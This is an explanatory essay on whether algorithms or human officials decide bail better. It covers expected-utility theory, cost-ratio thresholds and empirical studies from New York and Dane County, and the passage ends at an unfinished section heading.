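# Decision-theoretic rationality and human judgement in automated government decisions

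## What does decision theory ask, and what else do officials bring?

Governments now use software to make or shape decisions that officials once made alone, such as who is jailed before trial, who receives a benefit, whose tax return is audited and who may build. Many of the people who design and study these systems judge them by decision-theoretic rationality, a standard from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. By this standard, a good decision-maker gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Critics reply that officials also notice what is unusual about a case, decide what should count when values conflict, and have to answer for the result. The two sides disagree about how much of this work a government can hand to a machine, and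 whether an official should ever reject the option with the highest expected value.

A bail hearing packs most of this into a few minutes. Suppose a man of 23 comes before a judge on a charge of stealing copper pipe from a building site. He has two earlier thefts on his record. The prosecutor wants him in jail until the trial and his lawyer wants him home. A risk-assessment program puts the chance that he will commit another offence before trial, if the judge lets him go, at 20%. She has to detain him or release him. (Real courts can also impose conditions such as an electronic tag, and they worry about defendants who fail to turn up. Two options and one risk are enough to show how the reasoning works.)

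### Expected utility

Three things can happen. The man goes home and stays out of trouble, or he goes home and offends, or he sits in jail.

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely an outcome is. Theorists differ over whether it measures a person's confidence, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). The program's 20% comes from past cases, in which about one in five released defendants with records like his offended. A *utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is. It need not stand for money, pleasure or self-interest. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

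If the judge gives the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst 0 and jail 0.7, release has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so she should release the man. If she gives jail 0.9 instead, she should detain him, even though the chance of the worst outcome is still 20% and she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. The decision changes because the differences between the utilities have changed. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two walkers facing a 60% chance of rain. Both prefer staying dry without an umbrella to staying dry with one, and both rank getting wet last, yet one should take the umbrella (an expected utility of 5 against 4) and the other should leave it at home (4.4 against 4).

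The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed finding a number like 0.9 by asking about gambles. The judge says how high the chance of an offence would have to be before release seemed to her no better than jail. If she answers 10%, she values jail exactly as much as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, so jail is at 0.9 on her scale.

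### Why anyone should choose this way

One argument for maximising expected utility is about the long run. If a court hears thousands of similar cases, the average result per case will very probably be close to the expected value, so a court that always chooses the option with the higher expected utility will almost certainly do better over the year. The usual objection is that people make many of their important choices only once. This objection is weaker for courts, because they hear thousands of cases, but it still applies to each defendant, who has only one hearing.

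The other argument is a theorem about preferences between gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It needs four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out.

*Completeness* means that the judge can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this for values as different as liberty and safety. *Transitivity* means that if she ranks jail at least as high as a tag, and a tag at least as high as release, she ranks jail at least as high as release. This rules out circular preferences. The standard defence is that a person with circular preferences will make a series of swaps, pay for one of them, and end up with what he started with but less money.

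*Continuity* means that if one outcome is the best, another the worst and a third in between, some gamble on the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. Even a terrible outcome is therefore worth risking for the chance of a better one, if the risk is small enough. People balk at the idea of risking death for $10, but they take a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Any release carries some tiny chance of a killing, so a judge who would accept no chance at all would have to jail everybody.

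*Independence* means that a preference between two gambles should not depend on what they have in common. If she prefers one outcome to another, she should also prefer a 30% chance of the first to a 30% chance of the second when the other 70% is the same in both. This is the condition people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais noticed that many people would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share is changed to a 66% chance of nothing, the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Independence rules out this pair of choices, but many thoughtful people still see nothing irrational in it.

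Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. Her preferences determine these utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The theorem is a strong result about the consistency of preferences, but it provides no test of whether they are reasonable. A judge who considers three months in jail trivial and one who considers it catastrophic can both satisfy every condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem also provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. This hardly matters when people choose only for themselves, but a bail decision weighs the defendant's liberty against other people's safety. Someone has to decide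 how much weight to give each, because the mathematics does not determine it.

### The threshold

The two mistakes a judge can make show what that somebody must supply. She can detain a man who would not have offended (a false positive, with cost C_FP), or release a man who goes on to offend (a false negative, with cost C_FN). Here, correct decisions have zero cost, and p is the probability that he offends if released.

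Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Release is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. She should detain him when release is the more costly of the two:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Multiply out the right-hand side and collect the terms in p:

p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP

Divide, and the rule is to detain when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

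If a missed offence and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold for detention is 1/2, and a man with a 20% chance of offending is released. If a missed offence is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, about 9%, and the same man stays in jail.

| How the court weighs the errors | Detain above | The man at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Needless detention ten times as bad | 91% | goes home |
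| Equally bad | 50% | goes home |
| Missed offence four times as bad | 20% | a tie |
| Missed offence ten times as bad | 9% | stays in jail |

The units cancel, so only the *cost ratio* matters, which is how many times worse the court considers one kind of error than the other. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer was about convictions, but a court that applied it to bail would be in the top row.

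We can measure each loss as the difference in value between the wrong decision and the right one for the same kind of defendant. A correct decision then counts as zero loss, even though jailing a man who would have offended still takes up a cell and may lose him his job. On the judge's earlier scale, with jail at 0.9, a needless detention loses 0.1 and a missed offence loses 0.9. The threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, the same chance of offending at which she said she could not choose between release and jail.

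The program's 20% supports release on two rows of the table and detention on another, so the judge cannot decide from that figure alone. A more accurate program would not change that. Believing that a missed offence is the worse mistake isn't enough either, because that only puts the threshold somewhere below 50%, and 20% could be on either side of it. If the program prints "high risk" instead of 20%, the label already depends on an assumption about how much worse one mistake is than the other, whether or not anyone chose that assumption on purpose.

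The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the general version of this argument, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. For any group of people with identical data, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group and on the scoring rule used to judge the predictions. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". Once people have fixed the scoring rule, the only task left for judgement is estimating rates, which is what statistics is for. For this reason, he describes the contest between statistical formulas and experts as rigged, although he accepts that the formulas win.

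### What the judge adds

Suppose the court has settled on a ratio of ten. The threshold is then 9% and the man is at 20%, so the answer is jail. Then his lawyer mentions that he committed both earlier thefts with his older brother, who planned them and began a six-year sentence last month.

*Contextual judgement* is the ability to see which facts of a particular case matter, including facts that no rule or dataset foresaw. The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose research helped show that formulas generally predict better than experts. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero.

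None of this refutes decision theory. If the judge now thinks the risk is 5%, the man goes home under the same rule. Contextual judgement competes with a program that has a fixed list of inputs, but an expected-utility calculation can include whatever the judge notices. The remaining factual question is how often judges are right when they think they have spotted a broken leg. Recht reports that Meehl thought one should count how often the expert is right when he insists that a case is different.

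Recht quotes a more radical version of this argument from the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because that depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments of this kind by pointing out that if every patient is unique, the doctor's experience of other patients is worthless too. His point seems to apply to the judge. If she discounts the risk because the brother is gone, she is relying on what she has seen happen to other younger brothers. But the man belongs to many groups at once (23-year-old thieves, thieves with two convictions, thieves whose partner is in prison), each with its own rate of reoffending, and Hill's reply does not help her choose among them.

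*Normative judgement* is deciding what ought to count, and how much, when values or rules conflict. If the man looks after a small daughter, it takes normative judgement to decide whether the harm to her belongs in the cost of detaining him. It also takes normative judgement to decide how far a court may go in jailing him, before any trial, for something he might do. The answers don't alter the 20%, but they either set C_FP and C_FN or give reason to doubt that two costs are the right way to frame the decision. Some critics hold that jailing a man on a forecast wrongs him whatever the ratio of the two costs. A decision theorist can respond by making C_FP enormous, but the critics will say that this treats a limit on what the state may do as one more harm to be weighed.

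Both kinds of judgement require *discretion*, the freedom that law leaves an official to choose among permissible decisions. In the Bail Reform Act of 1984, for instance, the United States Congress listed factors that federal judges must consider, such as the nature of the charge, the weight of the evidence, family ties and danger to the community, but did not specify how much each should count. Discretion permits careful judgement but does not ensure it, since a judge can use it to read the file closely or to jail people because she dislikes their looks.

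Officials also bring answerability, which is not part of the formula. Under the same Act, a judge who orders detention has to write down her findings and reasons, and the defendant can ask for a review. Even with a perfect probability and a cost ratio that everyone endorsed, the defendant might still have nobody who owed him an explanation. A program can print reasons, but nobody can reprimand it or vote it out.

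### Three kinds of software

People who argue about "the algorithm" in a courtroom are often talking about different machines.

A county might program its bail schedule, a table that gives a sum of money for each charge. The software looks up the sum for a charge such as theft. This is a fixed rule, like the income limits for a tax credit that Recht uses as his example, and it doesn't predict or optimise anything. Whoever wrote the table made the trade-offs, and the computer only applies them quickly and to everyone.

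The risk score in the copper-pipe case is a statistical prediction. Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* quotes Recht, who pictures a spreadsheet in which one column is blank for all the new rows. The engineer tries out formulas on the old rows, where the column is full, and keeps the one that fills it in most accurately. The *objective function*, meaning the quantity that engineers build a system to maximise or minimise, is prediction error. It does not include liberty or public safety, which are considered afterwards, when someone picks the threshold.

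A language model is a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. A court could give one the whole file and ask for a draft decision. Recht counts these models as statistical pattern recognition too, which fairly describes how they learn. But their training optimises fit to text and reward on other tasks, so a model can recommend detention without multiplying any probability by any cost. It will do that calculation if asked, using the ratio in the request or one of its own. It can also use what the file says about the brother, which the risk score cannot.

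These differences affect which criticisms apply. The criticism that an optimiser sacrifices whatever nobody measured is serious for a risk score with a built-in cut-off. It does not apply to the bail schedule, where the more likely fault is that the rule ignores the details of the case. It applies only indirectly to a language model, because it is hard to say what, if anything, the model is optimising when it writes about bail.

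### From Weber to Recht

The wish for decisions that work like a calculation is older than the computer. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that modern bureaucracy succeeds because it follows calculable rules "without regard for persons". He thought it worked better the more completely it excluded love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation. Weber noted that jurists angrily rejected the picture of a judge as a machine that takes in papers and fees and gives out verdicts, and he suspected they were angry because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come close to it. He was uneasy about this impersonality, but it would help a defendant whose judge dislikes him.

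Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later helped to found artificial intelligence, asked whether officials could calculate like that at all. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and the papers that followed, he developed the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people have too little time, knowledge and mental capacity to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. A judge with five minutes per case is an example. Simon did not think faster computers would remove this difficulty for every problem. In a passage that Programmable Mutter quotes from *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he wrote that designers of cities and economies must give up trying to "optimize some hypothesized utility function".

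Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different objection. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled his colleague John McCarthy asking what judges know that one could not tell a computer, and answering "nothing". Weizenbaum was willing to grant that computers could produce judicial decisions, but he held that people ought not to give them the job. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgement. Progress in AI does not weaken his position, which is its strength, but this also means that no experiment could count against it.

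Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, published by Princeton University Press in March 2026, belongs to this line of thought. Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, finds it similar to Weizenbaum but much calmer in tone, and Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, quotes a sentence that Weizenbaum might have written: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." Recht argues that what he calls mathematical rationality (optimisation, game theory, randomised trials and statistical prediction) works extremely well in a "sweet spot" where outcomes are clear, data are good and people agree on the goal. Elsewhere it can go wrong systematically. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* retells his story of the search for the cheapest adequate diet for Americans during the Great Depression. The resulting diet cost under $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk,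 cabbage, spinach and navy beans. It answered the question as posed, but the calculation did not include taste.

Recht places politics outside the sweet spot because people there disagree about the cost function itself, for example over whether a town should spend its money on a playground or a fire station. The economist Dan Davies, in Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, concludes that the important work is deciding what to measure and what to optimise, and that this is a good place to bias the result without being detected. The bail threshold supports his point, because whoever sets the cost ratio settles most of the cases near the line.

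It is less clear where bail falls. Rushton, in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, lists Recht's five tests for when to use machine learning: a pattern that should be stable over time, no way to write the rule by hand, plenty of data, plenty of computing power, and low stakes if the machine errs. Bail has plenty of data, but a defendant's liberty and other people's safety are at stake. Yet Recht's 2025 paper includes parole among the subjects where simple formulas have done at least as well as experts. The two are consistent if the test about stakes concerns prudence and the paper concerns accuracy, but then high stakes are no reason to think a judge would be more accurate.

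Driving is a shakier example. Rushton reports that the book uses it to show human judgement outdoing the machine, and adds that existing self-driving cars keep to a few specific places. Programmable Mutter points out that engineers have found self-driving far harder than they expected and still have many odd cases to solve, but that they have used brute force to make it far more plausible in different environments than it used to be. A task that doesn't suit machines today may suit them later, so a list of things that machines do badly is a weak foundation for the judge's authority.

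The sharpest review is by Kun (2026), a mathematician and programmer who agrees with much of the argument. He complains that computing is peripheral to the book, since the failures it describes could all have happened with pencil and paper, and that present-day automated decisions, such as predictions of reoffending, are largely missing. The first complaint matters little for government decisions, because the threshold rule also works on paper and the cost ratio is just as contestable there. The missing cases are a real gap. Kun points out another gap, which is that Recht suggests there are ways of knowing besides the statistical one but does not explain what they are. Anyone who defends giving the judge the last word needs that explanation, including what she does with the news about the brother and how often she is right when she acts on similar news.

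## Do algorithms predict better than officials?

Whether the judge should act on the news about the brother depends partly on how well experts forecast when they rely on more than a formula. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts, on matters such as success in training or a return to crime, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

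The standard example of when to overrule a formula is Meehl's Professor Glotz, who is predicted to go to the movies but has a broken leg. A broken leg is rare, easy to check and almost decisive, so it should override the formula. Few of the facts that come up at a bail hearing are like that. The court can check that a defendant's older brother is in prison, but nobody knows how far this lowers the defendant's risk. An expert who is free to overrule the formula may do so too often, and her predictions may then be less accurate overall than the formula's.

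### What court records leave out

Bail seems well suited to testing whether algorithms predict better than officials, because courts make thousands of similar decisions. Courts also keep records of how released defendants behave, though they have no such records for the defendants they jail.

Suppose that 100 men with records like the copper-pipe defendant's come before a strict judge. She releases 80, of whom 16 offend, and the other 20 wait in jail. If she chose those 20 more or less at random, about 4 of them would have offended had she released them. If she chose them because they made threats in the courtroom, it might have been 15. In this problem, which researchers call *selective labels*, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes they can see. This makes it hard to test an algorithm that would jail a different 20, because it would release some of the men the judge jailed, and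 nobody knows how many of them would have offended. Assuming that they would have behaved like released men with the same record means assuming that the judge saw nothing useful outside the record, which is the point in dispute.

Researchers can partly get around this problem in courts that assign cases at random. Suppose a more lenient judge in the same court gets another 100 men from the same pool. He releases 90, and 20 of them offend. Leaving chance aside, at least 20 of any such 100 men would offend if released, and at most 30 (if all 10 of the men he jailed would have offended). Only 16 of the men the strict judge released offended, so between 4 and 14 of the 20 she jailed would have done so, a rate of 20% to 70%. That range is wide, but without the lenient judge's cases it would be 0% to 100%.

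Even complete data on outcomes would not show whether a judge had forecast badly. She might judge both risks correctly, yet release a father at 30% risk and jail a single man at 20% because she cared about the father's small daughter. If we counted only offences, she would seem to have ranked the two men's risks wrongly. The daughter's welfare is an *omitted payoff* here, a legitimate aim of the decision-maker that the algorithm's objective leaves out. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied systems that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. They list a related problem among the recurring faults, the difficulty of measuring what we truly care about. Courts care about crime, for example, but their records show arrests, which also depend on where the police look.

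### The New York simulation

The best-known attempt to deal with both problems is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used part of the data to build a model out of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it, and tested it on cases they had held back. The model's inputs were facts that the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record.

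New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the model predicts failure to appear. The researchers call this "crime" for convenience, which people who quote their results often miss. The narrow law reduces the problem of omitted payoffs, because judges had fewer legitimate aims that the model might leave out.

The judges and the model often disagreed. The model predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of failing to appear, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% later committed other crimes, which suggests that the judges could not reliably tell which of these defendants were safe to release.

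Another possibility is that the judges knew the risk and accepted it. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this using the random assignment of cases to judges. If all judges rank defendants by risk and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the next riskiest people. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 in every 100 defendants and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. Had they jailed the riskiest first, they could have achieved the same cut by jailing an extra 6.3 in every 100. This part of the study is the most convincing, because it relies only on jailing different people from among those whom lenient judges release, and the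 outcomes for those people are on record.

The headline figures come from a bolder simulation, in which a court releases people in order of predicted risk, starting with the safest. This court would release some people whom real judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports the researchers' finding that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

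Kleinberg and colleagues got broadly similar results when they assumed that jailed defendants were much riskier than their records suggested. They also looked for omitted payoffs, and found that the simulated court could jail a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did, and that violent crime fell too. A model trained on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties gave similar results. These checks cover only the aims that the researchers thought of and had data on. The data had no information about a defendant's daughter, for example. The simulation also assumes that a court would follow the algorithm every time, which the researchers did not recommend.

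The researchers then built a second model, which predicts the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It estimates how likely judges are to release someone with a given charge and history. The researchers simulated a court that released people starting with those whom judges were most likely to release. The model had less information than the judges, since it included nothing that happened in the courtroom. If judges depart from their habits because they have noticed important facts that the model lacks, they should do better than the simulated court, but they did much worse.

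So the things that make a judge depart from her usual decisions, such as the defendant's manner or her own mood, make her forecasts worse on balance. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites other evidence of such noise. In one study, Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after an unexpected defeat for the Louisiana State University football team. In another, New Jersey judges recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what had happened was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

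Some of a judge's departures from her usual habits can be justified even if they make her less accurate on balance. If one departure in three were right, a model of her habits could still outperform her, but a court that could identify that third would gain from her judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so the other 10% may have been using relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

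Some of the errors are systematic. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, New York judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous.

### Mistakes or different priorities?

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all the judges pooled together. The economist Ashesh Rambachan points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) that this comparison reveals mistakes only if one assumes that judges share the same priorities and the same quality of private information. Rambachan tested judges one at a time, allowing each to have any private information and to weigh the two kinds of error in her own way.

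The threshold rule gives a way to test a judge's forecasts. If she forecasts accurately and detains everyone whose risk is above some threshold *t*, then the people she releases must have an average risk of at most *t*, and the people she jails an average risk of at least *t*, whatever she has noticed in the courtroom. This also holds within any group of defendants she judges by the same threshold. Now suppose that the people she released from the riskiest tenth of the group failed to appear 50% of the time, while those she jailed from the safest tenth would have failed to appear at most 30% of the time. (The second figure comes from comparing her with more lenient judges, as in the example of the 100 men.) Then *t* would have to be at least 50% and at most 30%, which is impossible. Her forecasts must therefore be wrong, whatever her cost ratio or private information.

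Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 New York judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Five to eight of them (20% to 32%) failed, depending on which defendant characteristics the researchers allowed to change the threshold. The often-quoted "at least 20%" is a minimum. A judge can make many mistakes and still pass, because the test detects only those that no explanation could justify. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as failures to appear, at least 64% of the judges failed.

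The judges who failed the test treated the safest and the riskiest defendants too much alike. Their clearest errors all concerned the safest or riskiest fifth of defendants, and the researchers found no violations among those in the middle.

This affects how much a court should automate. In the 2022 working paper behind the article, Rambachan simulated an algorithm that took over only the decisions at the two extremes, and only from judges who made systematic mistakes. The results were never worse than the judges' own, and were up to 20% better on a cautious measure that combines failures to appear with the number of people in jail. Handing over all the decisions made the results up to 25% worse for some ways of weighing the two harms. A plausible reason is that in the middle range, where the record is a poor guide, judges make good use of what they see in court.

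Rambachan acknowledges that the test works only if one assumes that some facts affect the judge's forecast without affecting how much she minds jailing someone. If every fact about a defendant could change her priorities, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with perfect forecasting. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which are not in the data. If married defendants were less likely to fail to appear, and judges minded jailing them less, a judge could fail the test without making any bad forecasts. That combination seems unlikely, but nobody can prove from a judge's decisions that she predicts badly without assuming something about what she is trying to achieve.

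### The Dane County trial

The New York studies reanalyse old cases, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, Harvard researchers ran an experiment in a working court. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of failing to appear and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. A separate formula turns these results into a recommendation.

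*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how court clerks calculated the score for every case from the middle of 2017 until the end of 2019. The official at the first hearing got a printout of the score and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The official always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. The main choice was between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released.

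It is unclear how many people's judgement the trial tested. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) write in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that "the same human judge" decided with and without the score. But Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that in Dane County court commissioners hold these hearings and judges usually take over later. Their report refers to commissioners in the plural. Either way, the officials all came from one county and there can't have been many of them, so an unusually good or bad one could have affected the result.

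Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They counted two kinds of error: cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who did offend. Selective labels hide the first kind, because nobody knows what people on cash bail would have done without it. Randomisation still makes it possible to measure how much the printout changed the number of these errors, though not the number itself. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 people would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If officials without the printout give 550 of them a signature bond, they demand needless bail from the other 150. If officials with the printout give one to 560, that number falls to 140. Nobody can observe the 700, but it is about the same in both halves of the trial, so ten more correct releases mean ten fewer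 needless demands for bail.

The printout made no significant difference to either kind of error, but it made officials agree with the recommendation slightly more often. Officials' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24% when they had, as calculated from the counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

The researchers also examined how the score would have done by itself. They could only calculate limits on the answer, because no group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone. Even so, decisions based only on the score would clearly have required needless bail more often than the officials' decisions did. There was no clear difference in the number of missed offences. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and its decisions were also harsher than the officials'. This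 is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is far behind the best models of 2026 and was given only the inputs to the score, without the police account or anything the lawyers had said.

Whether the officials' advantage matters depends on how bad a needless demand for bail is compared with a missed offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the officials' decisions were better than the score's if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the data could not show which was better. A court that thought a missed offence was ten times as bad as needless bail therefore could not use this comparison to decide whether to prefer its officials. But the evidence did not favour the score at any of the ratios they tried, which ranged from 1:100 to 100:1.

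*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, found that the printout changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% got a signature bond when the official had the printout and 58% when the official did not. Across the whole trial, 28% of people committed a new offence in cases with the printout and 27% in cases without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The printout also had no significant effect on failures to appear, days in jail or racial disparities.

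Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score didn't separate risky from safe people very well in Dane County, so following it more closely would not have helped much. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If that is right, even a perfect forecast would have prevented few offences. The first shortcoming on Wang and colleagues' list is the general problem that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

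*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that the court would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The county made this change without waiting for the final report, which came out four years later.

### Why the results differ

One algorithm did better than the judges in New York, and another did worse than the officials in Dane County. Both comparisons concern bail, but they have little else in common.

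| | New York | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Decision trees fitted to the city's own records | Points score meant for use anywhere in the country |
| Outcome | Failure to appear | New offence (in the main published results) |
| Choice | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| How often the algorithm was harsh | As often as the judges, in the main simulation | More often than the officials |
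| Method | Simulation on past cases | Randomised trial, with limits calculated for the score alone |

In the half of the Dane County trial without printouts, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the officials imposed it in 25%. A rule that demands bail more often will usually demand it needlessly more often, even if it ranks people by risk just as well as the officials do. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the jailing rate fixed, so that only the ranking could differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation with the threshold the county had set. They found that it was worse than the officials' decisions if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence, but they could not determine which was better if the two are equally bad. A less severe threshold might have reduced the difference, though the final report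 suggests that the score also ranked people poorly.

The quality of the algorithms matters too. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms fail in criminal justice because they are badly built, and that they are easier to fix than people. They may be right, but the argument is hard to test because people can always blame a failure on poor construction. A county also has to choose among existing tools, most of which are much simpler than the New York model.

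### How accurate are the tools in use?

Researchers usually measure a risk tool by its *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who offended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can mislead. If 5% of people offend, a tool that predicts nobody will is right 95% of the time.

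Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial, including the Public Safety Assessment. Given one person who goes on to have the predicted outcome and one who doesn't, such a tool ranks them in the wrong order roughly three times in ten. For nine tools used in sentencing, the larger studies found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. These tools do better than chance, but they make enough errors that a judge with other useful information could improve on their predictions.

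Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed evidence on whether machine learning beats older formulas at this task. They suggest that a handful of facts such as age and past convictions may not contain the complicated patterns that machine learning is good at finding. They identified only one machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. To apply the threshold rule, a court also needs the tool to be calibrated, which means that about 20% of the people it rates at a 20% risk do offend. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still double every risk, so a court relying on it could jail people whose true risk is below the threshold. Very few studies report calibration.

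Laboratory experiments can give people and machines the same facts, and in some, volunteers recruited online have predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that in the best-known experiment the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, which no judge does. Without this feedback, people did considerably worse. The volunteers also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick these out from police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner.

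Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that nobody can yet say with confidence which tools predict best, or how well a tool will work outside the place where researchers studied it. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. The only randomised trial in their review tested a simple points score, so no experiment has yet shown what would happen if judges had a model like the one from New York. Bail is also easier to study than most government decisions, because researchers can check whether a defendant came back to court. When a court awards damages, no later event shows whether the amount was right, so researchers cannot count errors until someone decides what the correct award would have been.

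## Do officials improve on an algorithm by overruling it?

Suppose the program recommends jail for the copper-pipe defendant, and the judge releases him because his brother is in prison. This is an *override*, an official's decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Overrides directly test contextual judgement, because the official knows both the algorithm's recommendation and facts it left out. If her overrides don't improve on the recommendations, her extra knowledge isn't helping.

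Counting how often a judge is right when she overrules a risk tool does not show whether she improves on it. Most people whom the tool rates as dangerous do not offend, so a judge who released them all without looking at their cases would usually be right. She may also overrule the tool only because she weighs mistaken release against needless detention differently, which is not evidence of how well she assesses individual cases.

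A fair test compares a judge with the tool at the same release rate, as the New York simulation did. Suppose the tool would release 80 of 100 men and jail 20. The judge also releases 80, but she frees ten whom the tool would jail and jails ten whom it would free. If released, 40% of the men the tool would jail would offend, compared with 15% of the others. If she picks her ten from each group at random, the swap adds four offences and prevents 1.5 on average. She must therefore be good at spotting exceptions just to match the tool. Even at equal release rates, extra offences prove a lack of skill only if she had no legitimate aim besides preventing offences.

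### Sixty-two judges

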